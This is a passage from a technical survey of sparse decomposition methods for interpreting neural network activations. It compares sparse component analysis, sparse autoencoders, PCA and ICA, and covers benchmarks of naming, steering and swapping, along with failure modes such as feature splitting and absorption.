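The columns of U convert the neurons' activity into scores, and the rows of V reconstruct the activity from the scores. The first term is the reconstruction error. W is a diagonal matrix that can give quiet moments more weight, so that periods of strong activity don't dominate the fit. The second term penalises the scores, and the third pushes the rows of V towards being perpendicular. Each row of V must have unit length. Otherwise, the program could reduce the penalty by halving every score and doubling every loading.

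SCA is very close to the elastic-net regression of Zou and colleagues. Their method penalises the L1 norm of the weights, |U|₁, whereas SCA penalises that of the scores those weights produce, |XU|₁. Their method also requires the rows of V to be perpendicular, which SCA only encourages.

### Why rotation matters

As with varimax, rotating the components within the space they span doesn't change the reconstruction or the explained variance, because (ZR)(R′V) = ZV for any rotation R. We therefore can't use the reconstruction error to identify the right rotation.

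Rotating the components does change the sum of the absolute scores. If two processes are active at different times and each component matches one of them, the scores are (1, 0) and then (0, 1), and their absolute values sum to 1 each time. Rotating by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), whose absolute values sum to 1.41, and makes both components active during both processes. Musacchio tested this on simulated data by trying many rotations of the first two principal components and keeping the one with the smallest average absolute score. The components' average correlation with the true processes rose from about 0.63 to 0.85, with no change in explained variance.

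The method fails if the processes overlap too much. Suppose two processes each last one unit of time at a constant strength of 1 and overlap for a time τ. The absolute scores on the correct components add up to 2 in total, whatever the overlap. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the absolute scores add up to √2 at each moment whether one process is active or both are, because (1, 1) becomes (1.41, 0). At least one process is active for 2 − τ, so the total is √2(2 − τ). The method fails when this total is less than 2, which happens when τ exceeds 2 − √2, or 0.586. Zimnik and colleagues report the same limit of about 58%.

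Beyond the limit, one component represents what the processes have in common and the other represents their difference. PCA produced the same error for the legal and number neurons in the four-neuron example. Zimnik and colleagues consider the limit acceptable because processes that nearly always occur together may not be separate, and only a new experiment could show whether they are. For a language model, the equivalent experiment is to add texts in which one feature occurs without the other. The exact limit depends on the assumption that the strengths are equal and constant.

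### What sparse component analysis found

Zimnik and colleagues applied SCA to activity in the motor cortex of monkeys that waited for a signal, reached for a target, held the position and then reached back. Each of the eight components they requested had more than 60% of its activity (measured as variance across reach directions) in one of three phases: preparing, moving or holding. SCA explained almost the same share of the variance as PCA with the same weighting, and predicted neurons and conditions left out of the fit equally well.

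They also compared SCA with sparse PCA on a version of these recordings, and sparse PCA left the three phases mixed. Many of the neurons were active in several phases, so a short list of neurons could not isolate one phase. Interpretability researchers expect the same situation with polysemantic neurons.

SCA didn't seem to produce sparse components when the data had none. When Zimnik and colleagues fitted it only to the waiting period, when preparation is thought to be steady, its components were no more concentrated in time than those of PCA. The penalty for non-perpendicular loadings matters because, without it, fitting too many components split the outward and return movements into largely separate components, although other measurements showed that the two movements share much of their activity.

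The example closest to a language model is a recurrent neural network trained on 15 cognitive tasks. Most of its units were active in many tasks. SCA found some components that followed the relevant stimulus, some that followed the network's decision, and some that changed abruptly when it was time to respond. In one task, the network had to report the direction of a brief stimulus, and in another, the opposite direction. After the stimulus disappeared, the decision component had opposite values in the two tasks, so it matched the coming answer instead of the stimulus. Zimnik and colleagues say that neither single units nor principal components showed such a clear division. They call the resulting account of the network's strategy putative because it relies on when the components were active.

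They also built a nonlinear version, which they describe as a sparse autoencoder with extra penalties for non-perpendicular weights. On recordings of monkeys turning a pedal, it needed 10 components to explain more than 70% of the variance in held-out data, compared with 40 for the linear version.

SCA and PCA explain similar amounts of variance, which shows that scores can be sparse without any loss of explained variance when there are fewer components than neurons, because rotating the components can be enough to make the scores sparse. But Zimnik and colleagues don't expect SCA to be especially useful for activity that is better described by more components than neurons. If language models rely on superposition, analyzing their activations requires a method that allows more components than neurons.

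### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE computes scores z from an activation x and then rebuilds the activation:

z = f(Ex + c)

x̂ = b + Dz

The columns of D are the components' loadings, scaled to unit length. The matrix E is the encoder, and b and c are offsets. The SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* have four times as many components as the activations have coordinates. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², and the main types of SAE differ in how they keep the scores sparse:

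- L1: f is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ|z|₁.
- TopK: f keeps the k largest positive values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises only the squared error.
- BatchTopK: f keeps the largest values in a whole batch of tokens, so that k is an average and some tokens can use more components than others.
- JumpReLU: f leaves a value unchanged if it is above the component's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training usually penalises the number of active components, with an approximate gradient for the thresholds because a count has no useful gradient of its own.

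The table shows their effect on two tokens with four perpendicular components. The component values before applying f are (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5) for token A and (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) for token B.

| Constraint | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 1 | (2.5, 0.7, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.3, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) |
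| JumpReLU, thresholds of 0.8 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) |

The L1 penalty reduces every positive score by λ/2, because (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2. The encoder can produce this reduction by lowering its offset. An L1 penalty distorts the loadings of sparse PCA in the same way. In an SAE, the distortion adds to the reconstruction error even when the right components are active. TopK and JumpReLU avoid it. TopK also lets the analyst set L0 directly, but it gives token B a second component that does little to reduce its reconstruction error.

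### Reconstruction error against L0

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting FVU against L0, similar to plotting explained variance against k for sparse PCA. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with several values of L0 and several numbers of components. The last column excludes PC1, which otherwise dominates the result.

| Components | L0 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
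| 3,072 | 32 | 0.83% | 18.3% |
| 3,072 | 64 | 0.68% | 14.9% |
| 3,072 | 128 | 0.51% | 11.3% |
| 1,536 | 64 | 0.80% | 17.6% |
| 6,144 | 64 | 0.59% | 13.1% |

Doubling L0 from 32 to 64 reduces the FVU outside PC1 by 3.4 percentage points, and doubling it again to 128 reduces it by another 3.6. Each extra active component therefore helps less than the one before, but the curve has no clear bend in this range that would suggest where to stop.

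The number of components matters almost as much as L0. At an L0 of 64, halving the number of components raises the FVU outside PC1 by 2.7 points, so two SAEs with the same L0 are comparable only if they have similar numbers of components.

Delisle and Tan reached much lower values of L0 on Pythia-1.4B by adding increasingly strong L1 penalties to a TopK SAE with k = 64. The FVU outside PC1 rose from 22.8% at an L0 of 64 to 27.3% at about 50 and 53.5% at about 8. Some of this increase must come from the penalty shrinking the scores, so it overstates the variance lost by using fewer components.

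FVU also doesn't measure how much the missing variance matters to the model. To measure that, Delisle and Tan replaced the activations with their reconstructions and recorded the increase in the model's loss. Among their nine models, Pythia-70M had the lowest FVU outside PC1, at 11.3%, but its loss rose by 0.176, compared with 0.089 for Llama-3.1-8B, which had an FVU of 25.5%. FVU is thus more useful for comparing SAEs on the same activations than for comparing different models.

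### How the wrong L0 mixes features

L0 can change which directions the SAE learns, in addition to setting the balance between simplicity at low values and accuracy at high values.

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One fifth of the tokens have only the first feature, one fifth have only the second, one fifth have both, and the rest have neither. A feature always has strength 1 when present. The table compares the correct pair of components with a pair in which the second component is tilted towards the first. All scores are the best nonnegative ones available, and the offset b is zero.

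| Components | FVU with k = 1 | FVU with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 41.7% | 0% |
| (1, 0) and (0.53, 0.85) | 15.9% | 11.5% |

With k = 2, the correct pair reconstructs every token. With k = 1, the correct pair misses one feature on every token that has both. The leaning pair more than halves the error by representing those tokens with one component that partly captures both features. An SAE trained with k = 1 would therefore learn a mixed component, which would give it a lower FVU at the same L0.

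Some tokens in this example need two components, and TopK with k = 1 can't give them the capacity that other tokens leave unused, even though the average token has only 0.8 features. BatchTopK with an average of 0.8 active components per token could keep the correct directions and rebuild everything.

The cosine between the two components rises from 0 with k = 2 to 0.53 with k = 1, and a rise like this is a useful warning sign. An analyst can check for it by training SAEs at several values of L0 and seeing whether the components within each SAE become more similar to one another as L0 falls. Some features may have similar directions in the model itself, so the change between settings is more informative than the cosines at a single setting.

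If L0 is too high, TopK activates more components than it needs. Delisle and Tan found an extreme case on tokens with massive activations, which lie mostly along PC1. In three models, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active components had directions at least slightly aligned with PC1, although one well-aligned component could have represented most of the activation. On ordinary tokens in GPT-2, only about three active components did. A fixed k can therefore be too high for some tokens and too low for others in the same text.

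### Comparison with PCA at 64 active components

Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with two kinds of PCA reconstruction, both of which use PC1 and 64 other components. Fixed PCA always uses the next 64, while adaptive PCA chooses the 64 with the largest absolute scores on each token. The SAEs had 64 active components in total, so PCA had a slight advantage. The table shows the FVU outside PC1.

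| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 33.6% | 21.1% | 11.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 43.9% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.0% | 52.8% | 22.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74.5% | 63.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 58.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3% | 42.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.2% | 43.5% | 21.0% |

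Moving from fixed to adaptive PCA, which uses different components for different tokens, reduces the FVU by 18 points in GPT-2. The SAE has four times as many learned directions as there are dimensions, and using them reduces the FVU by another 22 points. In Pythia-6.9B, choosing components for each token reduces it by only 11 points, while the learned directions reduce it by another 36.

The comparison doesn't include sparse PCA, but the fixed PCA column gives an upper bound on the variance sparse PCA could explain. On the data used for fitting, no linear method with 64 fixed components can explain more of the variance outside PC1 than the 64 principal components do. Sparse PCA with 64 components would therefore leave at least about half of this variance unexplained in most of these models.

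Delisle and Tan made this comparison on activations that the SAEs had trained on, which could have favoured the SAEs. However, the SAEs' errors on separate test tokens were within about 1.5 points of those in the table, a much smaller difference than the gap to PCA. A stronger objection is that the comparison counts only the 64 scores for each token. Recording which 64 of 3,072 components are active takes about 7 more bits per active component, whereas fixed PCA needs no such list.

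### Agreement between training runs

PCA gives the same components every time, apart from their signs. SAE training starts from random numbers, so runs on the same data can end with different components. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier finding that only 30% of the features matched between runs on Llama-3-8B.

Five SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different starting points shared, on average, 45.8% of all their components between two runs, but only 6.4% of the 50 most important ones in each. A component counted as shared if another run had a component with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Its importance was measured by how much the model's loss rose when the component's scores were set to zero.

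The likely cause is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many ways. One component along PC1 needs a score of a to produce an activation of length a. Two components at 60 degrees on either side of PC1 can produce the same activation if each has a score of a, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK does not favor either solution. Another run may tilt its pair in a different direction, so that none of the components match those from the first run. Each component in a pair also looks important, because removing it leaves the sideways part of the other uncancelled and gives a squared error of a², the same as removing both.

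An L1 penalty does distinguish between the solutions, since the scores of the pair add up to 2a and the single component's score is a. Delisle and Tan therefore added a penalty β|z|₁ to the TopK objective:

| β | Top 50 shared | All components shared | L0 | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.0 | 13.94% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 64.0 | 13.89% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.8 | 13.87% |
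| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.5 | 13.87% |

The agreement among the top 50 rose to 94.9% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The components now pointed along PC1, but that was not the only reason they agreed. After Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 part of each matched pair, the average cosine between the remainders still rose from 0.165 to 0.831.

A test on Gated SAEs supports the explanation. These SAEs use one calculation to determine which components are active and another to determine how strong they are, and their usual sparsity penalty applies only to the first. On GPT-2, only 11% of the top 50 were shared. Adding a penalty of β = 0.1 on the scores raised this share to 89% when the penalty changed only the parameters that set the components' strength. The share was 10% when the penalty acted only through the encoder that both calculations use. SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1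 penalty had 95–100% agreement among the top 50 in all eight models tested.

The penalty needs tuning for each setup. In a second GPT-2 experiment, with ten starting points and a limit on the size of each gradient step, β = 0.3 made the SAE collapse. The median run had an L0 of 0.05 and reconstructed nothing outside PC1. Delisle and Tan also got high agreement without the penalty by removing PC1 before training, which raised the overlap in the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

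Agreement between runs doesn't prove the components are correct. In the example with two features and k = 1, one run could learn (1, 0) and (0.53, 0.85), and another could learn the mirror image, (0.85, 0.53) and (0, 1). Each component has a cosine of 0.85 with one in the other run, so all of them would count as shared, even though one component in each run mixes the two features.

### Independent component analysis

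Independent component analysis (ICA) can produce nearly sparse scores without a sparsity penalty. It looks for components whose scores are as statistically independent as possible. A common version works as follows:

1. Find the first d principal components.
2. Divide each component's scores by their standard deviation, so that all have variance 1.
3. Rotate the scores until their distributions are as far from normal as possible, for example by maximising their kurtosis.

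This works because a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to a normal distribution than the signals themselves. Suppose two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, with equally large positive and negative values. Each has a kurtosis of 100, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. An equal mixture of the two has a kurtosis of only 51.5, so the rotation that maximises kurtosis separates them. Because of the scaling in step 2, the final directions need not be perpendicular in the original activation space.

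ICA explains exactly as much variance as the d principal components it starts from, because it only re-expresses their scores. Starting from PC1 and the next 64 components of GPT-2, it would leave 54.5% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Keeping more components reduces that error, but their scores are rarely exactly zero, so every token uses nearly all of them. Reaching an L0 of 64 would require discarding the smaller scores, which would add error. Standard ICA also can't return more components than there are dimensions, which is a disadvantage if the model stores features in superposition.

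In the reaching experiment, Zimnik and colleagues found that ICA separated the phases of movement better than PCA but less sharply than SCA. On their measure of how strongly components concentrate in one phase, ICA scored 1.05 and SCA 1.30. Varimax rotation, applied to the scores rather than to the loadings as in sparse PCA, reached 1.12. Their software includes it as a fast approximation to SCA.

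ICA was also more sensitive to the number of components, d. When Zimnik and colleagues set d too high, ICA spread the variance over all the components and split activity that belonged together, whereas SCA's extra components mostly contained noise. An analyst who uses ICA to avoid choosing a sparsity weight therefore still has to choose d carefully.

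## Testing whether sparser components are easier to interpret

A component that uses ten neurons, or is active on few tokens, may still have no clear meaning or no effect on the model. Four tests check for this:

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Name the component from its strongest inputs and predict its scores on new text | Predicted and actual scores agree | The name fits only the strongest inputs |
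| Repeat the naming test on random directions and on an untrained network | Both do clearly worse | They do about as well, so a high score says little about what the network learned |
| Amplify, remove or swap the component | The output changes as the name suggests, and little else changes | The output stays the same, becomes incoherent or changes in unrelated ways |
| Put the reconstruction back into the model | The prediction loss rises only slightly | The loss rises sharply despite a high explained variance |

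Nearly all the published results concern SAEs, whose scores are sparse. They don't automatically apply to components with sparse loadings.

### Naming a component and predicting new inputs

In the automated version of the naming test, a language model reads texts on which a component is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict the component's activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

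Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues used this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early study of small Pythia models. They scored 150 components per method in the residual stream, comparing SAE features with single coordinates, random directions, principal components and ICA components. The SAE features scored far higher than the rest in the early layers, but ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAEs were barely ahead in the final layer.

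Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the test may partly explain the weak results in late layers, because components there may be easier to describe by the words they make the model produce, and the describing model isn't given those words. Individual scores also varied widely. Among the first five features of layer 1, the one described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while the one described as legal terms and court cases scored 0.19.

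An analyst applying the test to sparse PCA has to test positive and negative scores separately, because a component can have a clear meaning on only one side. The new texts should also include tokens with moderate scores. If a component's 20 strongest inputs are all legal texts but most of its weaker ones are recipes, a test on the strongest inputs alone would miss the recipes.

### Random directions and untrained networks

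A component can be easy to name for trivial reasons. Before the first layer, every occurrence of the word "the" has the same activation, apart from any information about position, so any direction gives them all the same score, even in an untrained network.

Thomas Heap and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, while others had random embeddings too. As another control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different representation each time it appeared.

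They sampled 100 components from each SAE and had a language model describe them. The model then judged whether highlighted tokens in new examples matched each description. They scored these judgments by AUROC, the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures, including explained variance, were also often similar for trained and random networks.

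The components did differ between the trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how evenly each component's activation was spread over tokens, using entropy, which is zero if the component responds to a single token and rises as it responds to more. Entropy stayed low in the random networks, whose components responded to particular tokens, but it increased with depth in the trained networks, where more components responded to many tokens. Both kinds of component can be easy to name, so a high average score doesn't show that a method has found anything the network learned.

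Earlier work that Heap and colleagues cite found clear differences between trained and random networks, both in one-layer networks and in networks that process chess games, so the result doesn't mean that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Nobody seems to have run this control for sparse PCA. Neurons in a random network can also respond to particular words, so short lists of neurons could easily pass the naming test there too.

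### Amplifying a component

A component that predicts a concept may still have no influence on the output. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering separately for 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from existing automatic labels of SAE features, then generated 72 texts with each concept and 72 without it.

For detection, they measured how well each method separated new texts with and without the concept, including texts that used related words in a different sense. For steering, they added the component's direction to the activations while the model answered an instruction. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the steering score combines the three by their harmonic mean. An answer that mentions the concept but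 is incoherent therefore scores zero. The averages were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

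The linear probe is one of the best detectors but steers worse than PCA. Choosing the SAE feature by using labelled examples, rather than by the feature's own label, raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but doesn't improve steering. The SAEs therefore detected poorly mostly because the labels were bad or the wrong feature was picked, not because they lacked suitable features.

SAEs beat PCA at both tasks in all four layers, but the PCA in this test was very limited. Wu and colleagues used a single component per concept, the first principal component of the texts that contained it. Suppose the concept adds 2 to the activation in some direction on every token of those texts and 0 elsewhere. The difference in means finds that direction immediately. PCA on the positive texts can't find it, because the activations don't vary along it once the mean has been subtracted. Including the negative texts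 would give the direction a variance of 1, but PCA would still miss it if any other direction varied more. (Wu and colleagues found no significant improvement from including them.)

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the test was unfair to SAEs. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and labelled each feature with the user-assigned tag that best fitted how often the feature was active in a post. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

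Better labels clearly help, but the two studies tested different things. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features that best matched a tag, so they show that an SAE contains some features that steer well, not that a typical one does. The tags were also easier concepts, since prompting improved too. In their tests, SAEs with a low L0, around 10 active components per token, steered only slightly differently from less sparse ones. An earlier study had found the strongest link between interpretability and steering in the sparser SAEs.

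All these results are about sparse scores. The closest evidence on sparse loadings comes from Shafran and colleagues' steering tests, in which components with few neurons beat SAEs.

### Swapping a component between two inputs

Amplifying a direction can push the activations far outside their normal range. A gentler test runs the model on two inputs and copies some of the components' scores from one to the other. Cunningham and colleagues did this with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should continue with "Bob". They copied in SAE scores from a version with a different name and measured how closely the model's predictions matched its predictions for that version.

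In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, researchers needed to copy fewer sparse autoencoder (SAE) features than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to the target. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. But stronger penalties made the reconstruction worse, so the sparsest SAEs couldn't get as close to the target however many features the researchers copied. This is one of the few experiments to vary sparsity directly and show both its benefit and its drawback.

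Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used swaps on a larger scale in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. One task is a multiple-choice question about an object's colour. They hypothesise that the model first finds the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position. To test this, they copy components from a question whose answer is second into one whose answer is fourth. If the components represent position, the model should now give the second letter listed in the question that received them. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

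For PCA, SAEs and the plain coordinates of the activation, a training procedure chose which components to copy. A supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learned its directions from the task itself. The table averages the results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B over layers and over the variables in each task:

| Method | Science questions (ARC) | Colour questions | Facts about cities | Carrying in addition |
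|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 81.5% | 85.8% | 65.0% | 42.5% |
| Plain coordinates | 74.8% | 74.8% | 58.7% | 40.0% |
| PCA | 74.5% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 34.5% |
| SAE | 63.3% | 65.5% | 55.8% | 35.0% |
| Whole activation | 55.3% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 32.0% |

PCA scores 11 points higher than SAEs on the science questions but 9 points lower on the colour questions. Mueller and colleagues suspect the amount of data is the reason. The colour task has only about 100 training examples, and 100 centred activations determine at most 99 principal components in a space with thousands of dimensions. The SAEs had already been trained on large amounts of general text. PCA did no better on the colour questions than copying the whole activation, which fits this explanation.

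The rankings in *AxBench* and *MIB* therefore differ because PCA was limited to one component in *AxBench*, which had to be the right one, but could use any set of components that worked in *MIB*. Components chosen this way did better than the SAE features on the science questions and almost as well on city facts and addition. Neither benchmark shows that one method is better in general. *MIB* also scores components on how well they work together, so a set can score well even if none of its components has a clear meaning alone.

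Each plain coordinate is a component with a cardinality of 1, so the coordinate results are relevant to sparse loadings. In every task, the plain coordinates equalled or beat PCA on average. However, the training procedure could combine many coordinates, and they came from the residual stream, whose axes have no clear meaning. DAS did better than both, so directions that mix coordinates can be more useful than the coordinates themselves.

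Later methods have improved on these baselines. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduces an unsupervised method based on regions of activation space, which beat SAEs by up to 15 points on the colour questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports large improvements from nonlinear methods on the same benchmark. If the model represents some variables nonlinearly, a linear component can't isolate them at any level of sparsity.

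### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

The tests so far concern individual components or small sets. To test a whole decomposition, researchers replace the activations with their reconstruction and measure the rise in the model's prediction loss. The rise depends on the layer, so they often compare it with the rise when all activations are set to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss)/(loss with zeros − normal loss)

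This figure can make a reconstruction look better than it is. If the normal loss is 3, replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 10, and replacing them with the reconstruction raises it to 3.35, then the loss recovered is 95%. But a rise of 0.35 means the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 30%. Reports should therefore give the rise in loss alongside the percentage. Heap and colleagues also note that the measure makes sense only for a trained network, because a random network predicts badly whatever its activations are.

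A few sparse components usually explain too little variance to replace the activations without ruining the model's predictions. It is more useful to compare them with the same number of ordinary principal components. If sparse components raise the loss by 2.1 and ordinary ones by 2.0, sparsity accounts for only 0.1 of the increase, even though neither set is a good substitute for the activations. The analyst can also remove only the components under study and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

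### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

Explained variance measures how much the activations vary along a direction, but not how much that direction affects later layers. Suppose direction A has a variance of 100 and direction B a variance of 1, and that the next layer multiplies the scores on A by 0.01 and those on B by 2. Sparse PCA would select A because it has 99% of the variance in the activations, but B accounts for 99.8% of the variance after this multiplication.

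Deng, Jin and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B together with a small, 24-dimensional linear part that could represent anything active on most tokens (*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, ICML 2026). This reduced the number of SAE components active on most tokens by up to 84%. It also improved two measures of how well the SAE isolates concepts, at the same level of sparsity.

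They then removed different parts of the activations and measured the loss:

| Part removed | Loss compared with normal |
|---|---|
| The learned 24-dimensional part | 7.5 times |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 times |
| The 787 SAE features best aligned with the learned part | 2.9 times |

The learned part covered almost the same directions as the top 24 principal components, but removing it did far more damage than removing those components. It also contained information about content. Removing it reduced a topic classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 SAE features related to the topics hardly changed the accuracy.

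A small difference in direction can have a large effect when the scores are large. For example, if an activation is (10, 0), removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 0), while removing (0.995, 0.1), which is less than six degrees away, leaves (0.1, −0.995). This adds an error of about 1 to the second coordinate, which matters if the model is very sensitive to that coordinate. This effect may partly explain the gap, although Deng and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the learned part is important in itself. The drop in topic accuracy supports their view.

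Removing a direction can also exaggerate its importance by producing activations that never normally occur in the model. Delisle and Tan found that fixing PC1 at its overall average raised GPT-2's loss, but fixing it at the average for each token position did not. Replacing a component's scores with values from other texts is therefore a useful check.

"Dense" here means active on most tokens, so Deng and colleagues' result is a problem for sparse scores in particular. A component with sparse loadings can still be active on every token. The learned part also included outlier coordinates, which a few loadings could represent well, but it overlapped with the top principal components too, and those may need many loadings.

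### How sparsity can split one concept

A penalty on the scores can make an SAE use several components for a single concept, which researchers call feature splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi show how this happens when a concept has more than one dimension. In their analysis, the months of the year form a ring, which takes at least two directions to represent.

Suppose that an SAE already has the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are enough to rebuild any point on the ring. The activation (0.71, 0.71) needs a score of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total. Adding a third component with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reduces the total to 1. If the loss is half the squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 per unit of score, the minimum loss for this activation falls from 0.131 to 0.095. The L1 penalty therefore favors adding the third component, even though it doesn't let the SAE represent anything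 new. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this result in general for L1 penalties and note that it doesn't cover TopK.

A strict limit on the number of active components also causes splitting. If only one component can be active on each token, an SAE needs 32 directions to reconstruct every point on a ring with an error of at most 10% of the point's length, and 315 to get within 1%. With two active components, four directions are enough to reconstruct every point perfectly, because each of the two axes needs one direction for positive values and one for negative values.

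Among 77 SAE components selected for responding to month names in Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the activation on those names. They then trained an alternative that groups several directions into one unit and limits the number of active units. Among the eight units selected for this method, the two main ones accounted for 67% of the activation, and one of them contained the complete ring of months in calendar order. In GPT-2, the method also needed fewer scores to identify members of a concept family, but it reconstructed activations less accurately than a comparable SAE.

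Limiting the number of nonzero loadings, k, can also split a concept, but for a different reason. Suppose four neurons all respond to legal text, each with variance 1, and every pair correlates at 0.8. With k = 2, deflation can return one component with neurons 1 and 2 and another with neurons 3 and 4. Their scores correlate at 0.89, so they represent nearly the same thing. Raising k to 4 solves this, but raising L0 in an SAE trained with an L1 penalty doesn't necessarily remove the extra directions.

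### How a specific component absorbs part of a general one

Sparsity can also make a general component fail to respond where it should. Let the direction (1, 0) represent legal text and (0, 1) represent patents, which are always legal text as well. An ordinary contract has the activation (1, 0) and a patent has (1, 1). The table shows two pairs of components that both rebuild these activations exactly:

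| Components | Scores for a contract | Scores for a patent |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 |

The second pair uses only one component for a patent, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Its legal component is inactive on patents because the patent component also represents their legal content, an effect called feature absorption. If 20% of legal tokens come from patents, the legal component misses 20% of legal text, although it responds only to legal text. Its strongest inputs would still suggest the name "legal text", but someone who used it to detect legal text would miss every patent.

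*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that splitting and absorption typically appear as the number of components grows. Matryoshka SAEs counter this by requiring the first components to reconstruct the activations without the later ones. A general component must therefore still represent the cases that a later, more specific component also covers. The researchers trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large text dataset. The general components remained coherent even alongside specialised ones.

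*SAEBench* (2025), which compares SAE designs on many measures, found that Matryoshka SAEs separated features much better even though their reconstructions were slightly worse. An SAE that reconstructs more variance at the same L0 is therefore not necessarily better at anything else. Of the two pairs in the table, for example, the one that mixes the concepts has a lower L0 than the other and no greater error.

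This form of absorption is specific to sparse scores. In sparse PCA, a component's score is a fixed weighted sum of neurons, so adding a patent component can't set the legal component's score to zero. Absorption can happen in methods such as semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, where each score depends on what the other components explain. Components with sparse loadings can instead share or lose neurons that belong to both a general and a specific concept.

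### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept many of the negative results but argue that these results concern the wrong task. In *AxBench*, the researchers know the concept in advance and can collect examples of it, which makes supervised methods hard to beat. The same is true of another study they discuss, which found that, across 113 tasks, classifiers trained on SAE scores were no better than those trained on the original activations. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from.

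They think SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept matters. A researcher might want to know what makes readers click on a headline, without a list of possible answers. An SAE provides thousands of candidates, and the researcher can check which predict clicks. In examples they cite, components trained on headlines represented protests, economic inequality and questions about how to do something.

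This is a good reason not to judge unsupervised methods only against supervised ones. The same argument supports sparse PCA, because its scores are weighted sums of neurons, which a linear classifier trained on all the neurons can always use too. But the argument applies equally to ordinary PCA and ICA, so it doesn't show that sparsity helps with discovery. Discovery also makes the naming test more important, because when the concept is new, the researcher has no labelled examples that would expose a wrong name.

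### A direct test of sparse loadings

Existing studies don't compare the same method on the same layer with different numbers of loadings, which is the comparison that matters most for sparse PCA. Arora and colleagues provide indirect support for working with neurons. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the sets of MLP neurons they needed to reproduce subject–verb agreement were nearly as small as sets of SAE features with a similar effect. This shows that neurons are useful units, but not that a group of ten is easier to understand than a group of a thousand.

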